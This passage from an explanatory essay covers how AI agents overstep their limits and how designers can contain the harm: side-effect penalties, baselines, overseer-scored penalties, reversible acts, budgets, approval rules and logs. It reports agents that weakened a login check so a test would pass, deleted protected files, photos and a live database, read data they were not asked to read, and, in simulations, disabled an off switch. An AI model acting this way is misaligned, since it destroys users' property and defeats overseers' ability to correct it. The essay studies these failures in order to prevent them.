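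An agent can also overstep by misreading what the user wants. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a test of an administrator's page is failing with the message "unauthorized", and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Code rewrote the login check to let everybody through. The agent could still see the instruction, and the test did pass. But like the Outcome Pump, it treated the literal request as everything the user wanted, when the user presumably also wanted the login check to keep working.

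In another incident, someone asked an agent to "organize" a desktop, and it erased family photos. No sensible reading of "organize" includes deleting them. The agent may have misread the request and treated the photos as clutter. It may instead have meant to move the folder and deleted it by accident, an execution error that even a perfect understanding of the family wouldn't have prevented. The damage is the same in both cases, so an outsider needs the agent's log to tell which one happened.

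Some failures fit none of these descriptions, because the limit was clear and available to the agent, which overrode it. OpenHands, running on GLM-4.6, deleted a folder during a clean-up even though the scenario stated what was out of bounds and a file inside the folder was marked "do not delete". The shortcuts reported by Cao and colleagues may often work the same way, with the agent choosing a shortcut over a permitted method that was also available.

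These causes of overstepping need different fixes. Clarifying questions can help when an agent misreads what the user wants, but an agent that has forgotten an order to wait has no reason to ask about it. Botched work needs another safeguard, such as a backup.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. The decision suggests that OpenAI now treats overstepping as a reason to hold back a product, but it doesn't show how often assistants already on sale overstep.

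## Limiting the effects of initiative

However well the assistant reasons, it will sometimes misread Ruth, so its designers also need ways to limit the harm when it does. Suppose she asks it to clear the dining table, and the loose sheets there may be Ben's old drawings or Daniel's tax return. The assistant could clear the table by putting them in a drawer or in the recycling, but these acts have different side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not call for. Daniel can take the sheets back out of a drawer, but recycling them becomes irreversible once the lorry has emptied the bin.

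A flat ban on irreversible acts would go too far. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a machine that crosses a room with one that makes an omelette. The first shouldn't break a vase on its way, but the second has to break eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

r − β · d(x; b).

Here r is the reward, x is the state of the world after the act, and b is the baseline state with which the assistant compares x. The function d measures the distance between x and b, and β sets how much that distance matters. Walking round the vase takes only a few seconds, so a modest penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty.

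### Counting losses and counting changes

The simplest measure of distance asks whether the assistant could still get back to the baseline. It fails because breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred, since there is no way back after the first. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, which counts lost options. Let R(x; y) say how easily the assistant can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The measure is

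d(x; b) = (1/n) · Σ max( R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0 ),

summed over all n states y. Each further broken vase puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a list of goals instead of states, and count gains as well as losses. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. Written as an average over m goals, the measure is

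d(x; b) = (1/m) · Σ | V_g(x) − V_g(b) |,

where V_g(x) is the best the assistant could do at goal g starting from x. The goals on the list needn't include what the user really wants. The hope is that an act which leaves many goals about as achievable as before will also leave the right one achievable.

A list for the dining table could have just two entries: whether someone can find the papers and whether the family can use the table. The values are invented, and the baseline is leaving the papers where they are.

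| | Leave the papers | Drawer | Recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers can be found | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Table can be used | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The drawer does better than the recycling on both measures. But 0.4 of the drawer's 0.45 score for change comes from the table being usable, which is what Ruth asked for.

That makes β hard to set. Suppose a clear table is worth 1 point. β must be large enough to stop the assistant from recycling the papers when the drawer is full, but small enough to let it put them in the drawer when there is room. Any β between 2 and 20 gets both cases right if the assistant counts only losses, but β has to be between about 1.1 and 2.2 if it counts all changes. A designer who guesses β without knowing the household is much more likely to land in the wider range.

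Turner and colleagues penalize gains in what a machine can achieve, as well as losses, because of the off switch. A machine that is about to be turned off can achieve far more if it disables the switch than if it does nothing, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed the problem in a small simulation, in which versions that penalized only losses disabled the switch and versions that penalized every change left it alone. They also noted that penalizing every change can get in the way of changes people want. For a household, a separate rule against touching the switch seems simpler than a penalty on every improvement, although it protects only against a danger that somebody has thought of.

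The formulas also measure what the assistant can achieve, not what the family can. The assistant knows which drawer it used, so it can find the papers as easily as before. The 0.9 in the table is instead Daniel's chance of finding them. A household version would have to estimate that chance for each person, and its list would also need to include "Daniel's papers are in his order". If the list omits privacy, reading his hospital letter and resealing it adds no penalty under either measure.

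### What to compare with

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the assistant compares the home with how it was on Monday morning, when it started, it has a reason to prevent the irreversible changes that people routinely make themselves. For example, it has a reason to hide the chocolate cake from Daniel, because he can't undo eating it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either of the two measures took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

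Another candidate is the home as it would be if the assistant had been switched off since Monday. This gives the assistant no reason to hide the cake, but it can lead the assistant to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A household assistant might likewise hang up the wet washing and later return it to the machine, because the washing would still be there if the assistant had been off.

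The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each act with doing nothing at that moment. Once the washing is on the rack, doing nothing leaves it there, so the assistant gains nothing by taking it down. The assistant must also look ahead to the later effects of each act, because papers put in the recycling bin can be retrieved only until the lorry collects them.

With this baseline, both measures passed the sushi and vase tests and one where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. Their full method passed all of them and needed as few as five randomly generated goals to behave carefully, while an ordinary learning agent failed three. An earlier version of relative reachability failed two, but they expected it to pass if it used their baseline and counted gains.

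These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They took place in tiny grid worlds, where the best versions had a perfect model of every action's effects. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is impractical in more complex environments because it compares every state with every other. The experiments are still relevant to a household assistant because of the mistakes they revealed.

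### When doing nothing does harm

Inaction is a poor baseline when Ruth has asked for initiative, because a measure that counts changes from it penalizes the assistant for meeting needs but never for neglecting them. On Thursday evening the washing is wet. If the assistant leaves it, the chance that the clothes are fit to wear tomorrow is, say, 0.1. If the assistant hangs it up, the chance is 1. Hanging it up therefore counts as a change of 0.9, while leaving it carries no penalty under either measure because that is the baseline.

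Counting only losses solves half of the problem. The assistant then incurs no penalty for hanging up the washing, but it incurs none for leaving it either, so an assistant with a slight reason to save electricity would leave it.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a difficulty with comparing an action's effects to those of doing nothing. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and compared with a crash it hardly matters if the car's driving system spills the passenger's coffee. Similarly, if an assistant has a pan on the hob, walking away could start a fire, so ruining the dinner would count as a great improvement.

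The household's usual routine looks like a better baseline. Suppose that before the assistant came, Ruth moved the washing most evenings, and the clothes were fit to wear 90 per cent of the time.

| Baseline | Act | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing now | Leave the washing | 0 | 0 |
| Doing nothing now | Hang it up | 0.9 | 0 |
| Usual routine | Leave the washing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Usual routine | Hang it up | 0.1 | 0 |

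Neglect now incurs a penalty, and good help incurs none under the loss measure. This fits Ruth's case, since she stopped checking the machine because she had handed over the job.

The routine has its own defects as a baseline. If Ruth used to forget the washing every Thursday, the assistant is not penalized for leaving it on a Thursday, even though she probably hoped it would take care of that. The routine also goes out of date, because after a year the child is older than in the records from before the assistant arrived.

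A third possibility is to compare each act with the minimum a competent housekeeper would have done, such as keeping food from spoiling and wet clothes from going sour. This comes closest to Ruth's meaning, but somebody has to write the minimum down, and the list will leave things out. Krakovna and colleagues face the same problem with the car: "follow the road" would be a good baseline for driving, but they know of no easy way to define one for every task. For Ruth's household, the most workable combination is probably a short list of upkeep that must not lapse, the old routine for everything else, and a penalty on losses only.

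### A penalty for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Instead of calculating what the agent could still achieve, they have several overseers, usually smaller models, score each act it proposes. The penalty adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default act a₀:

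U(a) − λ · Σ | q_i(a) − q_i(a₀) |,

where U is the agent's own score for the act and q_i is the score from overseer i. The weight λ changes with experience. After each act it moves by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the act turned out badly and 0 if not, α is the rate of bad acts that the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α and η both at 0.1, a bad act raises λ by 0.09 and a good one lowers it by 0.01, so nine good acts cancel one bad one.

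The approach was tested on a text adventure game in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its moves on criteria such as honesty and harm.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
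| Always the default act | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, violations fell by about two fifths and the reward stayed the same. At the strictest target, the player earned little more reward than one that always took the default. The method also kept violations close to the target in a coding test in which the researchers had told the agent to plant security flaws.

Overman and Bayati assume that the default action never does harm. In their game, they could use the available move that broke the fewest rules as the default. In a home, unless someone already knows which action is harmless, an assistant that relies on this assumption will again leave the washing undone.

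Because the weight changes, the tolerated rate also works somewhat like a budget. If the assistant makes no mistakes for a month, λ keeps falling until the assistant makes some. That may be fine for breakfast bowls, but the assistant shouldn't become less careful with the hob because there hasn't been a fire. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to very rare disasters. It also depends on somebody reporting each bad act, and Ruth may not discover for months that the assistant recycled a receipt.

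### Acts the family can take back

Families can get much of the same protection from simpler limits, without a formula for everything they might want. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who work with software agents set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the results. Ruth handed over the housework to avoid having to watch, so she depends mostly on the limits and the review.

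One limit is to require the assistant to choose the reversible version of an action whenever one exists. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer to write drafts, do trial runs, use a recycle bin instead of deleting, and work in stages. In a household, the assistant can write a reply to the swimming teacher and leave it unsent, or put papers it is unsure about in a labelled box for a month.

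This limit works whatever caused the mistake, and it is the only one that covers both misunderstood wishes and badly done work. Daniel gets his tax return back whether the assistant took it for rubbish, forgot an instruction or picked up the wrong pile.

Preferring reversible actions doesn't protect information, because nobody can take back what the assistant's maker or a shop has already received. This is a serious gap, since Cao and colleagues found that agents overstepped mostly by reading data they shouldn't. A reversible action can also become irreversible if nobody notices it in time. And an assistant that never throws anything away will eventually fill the hall with boxes, leaving somebody to sort through a year of doubtful papers at once.

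The case for reversible acts rests more on common sense and past accidents than on experiments. Qu and colleagues mention that in 2026 a coding agent erased a company's live database along with its backup, which was stored in the same place. Similarly, keeping Daniel's papers in a box protects him only if the assistant can't decide to clear away the box.

### Limits on spending

A budget is the easiest limit to enforce, because the shop or bank can refuse a payment whatever the assistant believes. If the assistant can spend at most $80 a week, a misunderstanding about groceries can't cost more than $80 that week. The limit has to cover total spending, because a $20 cap on each purchase alone would still allow the assistant to place forty orders, or to keep a $5 monthly subscription running for years.

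A spending limit prevents only harm that comes from spending money. It wouldn't stop the assistant from giving away a bag of clothes or telling a neighbour what the hospital wrote. It also permits small unwanted purchases. In the simulated day of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the agent tried to add travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25, neither of which the user had requested. A cap of $20 per purchase would have blocked the pass but allowed the insurance. The study didn't test spending caps, but an experiment is hardly needed to show that they limit spending.

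### Classes of act that need approval

The assistant can also do some kinds of acts freely, ask before others, and refuse the rest. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, had a similar system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it asked for confirmation before acts with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declined high-risk tasks.

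Rules that users wrote for the agent did badly in the simulated day with the travel insurance and the lounge pass. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised the agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. In one group, every action needed the user's approval. In the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. In the third, users wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

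| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Every attempt to read private data was excessive, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. The 35 felt just as much in control as the other groups.

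The study can't show why people with their own rules approved more. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study covered a single scripted day with no real money or messages, and the difference from the group with a reviewing model could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. Everyone recruited in the last part of the study was put in the group with rules, though the result was similar without them.

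It suggests that a few firm rules would serve Ruth better than many cautious ones. "Never open anybody's post" lets her decide in advance, while "Ask before anything leaves the house" makes her decide each time, when she may be busy. She still needs some rules that tell the assistant to ask, since she does sometimes want to give clothes away, but she should keep them for acts where her answer varies.

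Firm rules work only if the assistant classifies each act correctly. The same project built software that sorted agents' tools by their descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have. Exact permissions work better. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a list of only the tools each request needed, unnecessary look-ups fell sharply and the agents still made the necessary ones. The researchers could write that list because they already knew which tools each request needed. Without such a list, making agents drop unjustified look-ups from their plans reduced the excess exposure of personal data by 43 per cent.

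Classes also miss harm that comes from combining several permitted acts. The assistant may put a bag in the car, lend the car to a neighbour, and ask the neighbour to drop off whatever is in the boot at the charity shop. Ruth might approve each of these on a different day without noticing that she has given away the clothes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links a new request to the agent's earlier acts and shows their combined effect. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions with this screen or one of three others. One of the three shows the same facts in chronological order, to test whether the links help or only the extra information does.

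*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that an agent waiting for approval suspend only the steps that depend on the unapproved act. For example, the assistant can leave the bag where it is and continue with dinner.

### A log with an undo button

A log lets the family find mistakes that the rules don't cover. Daniel can read "21:10, moved papers from dining table to hall drawer" and know where to look, and a button beside the entry could let him have the assistant put the papers back. A photograph of the table taken before the move would help the assistant restore their order.

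The log should record choices as well as movements. If the entry for the bag reads "taken to the charity shop", Ruth may assume that Daniel asked for it. If it adds "nobody said what the bag was for", she will look more closely. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure for revealing such choices. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks it for unresolved choices that matter and asks about them before doing any work that depends on the answer. Before reporting back, it reviews what went wrong and what it changed along the way. By default, ten tool uses or five minutes of work are enough to require a review of the results.

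An assistant that misunderstood a task may also describe it wrongly, so the record of its actions shouldn't rely on its own account. Qu and colleagues had to record their coding agents in two ways because many of the agents' file edits never passed through the command line, where a simple monitor would have caught them.

The main weakness of logs is that many people don't read them closely. Salerno and colleagues found that 31 per cent of the software practitioners they surveyed check an agent's changes step by step, and that 42 per cent sometimes cut short or skip its explanations because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of text. These are professionals checking their own work, and a parent reading a log at ten in the evening is unlikely to do better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a machine also weakens the skills that oversight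 requires. After a year, Ruth may no longer know what is usually in the freezer, so she may not notice an odd entry about it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three earlier systems that performed better with a person in the loop than agents did alone, which is some evidence for keeping people involved. But people could intervene in those systems while the work was going on, which a log does not allow. A log also comes too late for acts that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly says that reviewing messages to third parties and financial transactions afterwards may not be enough by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying the user without giving her any control. The paper recommends that users be able to pause the agent, withdraw its access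 and restore a safe state.

### More freedom for a good record

Limits that suit a new assistant will annoy a family that has had a good one for a year. The natural answer is to let the assistant do more without asking, one type of action at a time, as the family accepts what it does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests building narrow rules this way. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could offer to allow those messages and still ask about messages to anyone else. The paper also suggests a short countdown for canceling actions that can be undone. The study didn't test either idea.

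How long a record should be depends on the act. In the earlier example, the assistant could take the bag without asking only if it was more than 90 per cent sure. Suppose an assistant is in fact wrong one time in ten, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets 29 acts in a row right is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05,

so 29 acts without a mistake are fairly good evidence that it does better than that. For the grandmother's wedding dress, where the threshold was 99 per cent, the same reasoning calls for 299 acts.

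At four loads of washing a week, the assistant reaches 29 loads in under two months, but if the family gives away four bags of clothes a year, reaching 29 bags takes more than seven years. Letting the assistant earn freedom through its record therefore suits frequent, low-stakes jobs, where questions are also most tiresome. For rare, high-stakes acts, the record will never be long enough, and the family should expect to keep making those decisions itself.

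The count is also reliable only if Ruth notices mistakes. If she catches only half of them, an assistant that is wrong one time in ten has a 23 per cent chance of 29 acceptances in a row, instead of 5 per cent. Acts she has checked should count for more than acts she accepted without checking.

A good record in one class of task is little evidence of how the assistant will do in another. Folding towels well doesn't show that it knows which of Daniel's papers matter, and even within the laundry, thirty loads of towels don't prepare it for a jumper that shrinks. A software update also makes the record less reliable, because the updated assistant may behave differently. After an update, the family could leave the arrangements for reversible jobs unchanged and restart the count for the others.
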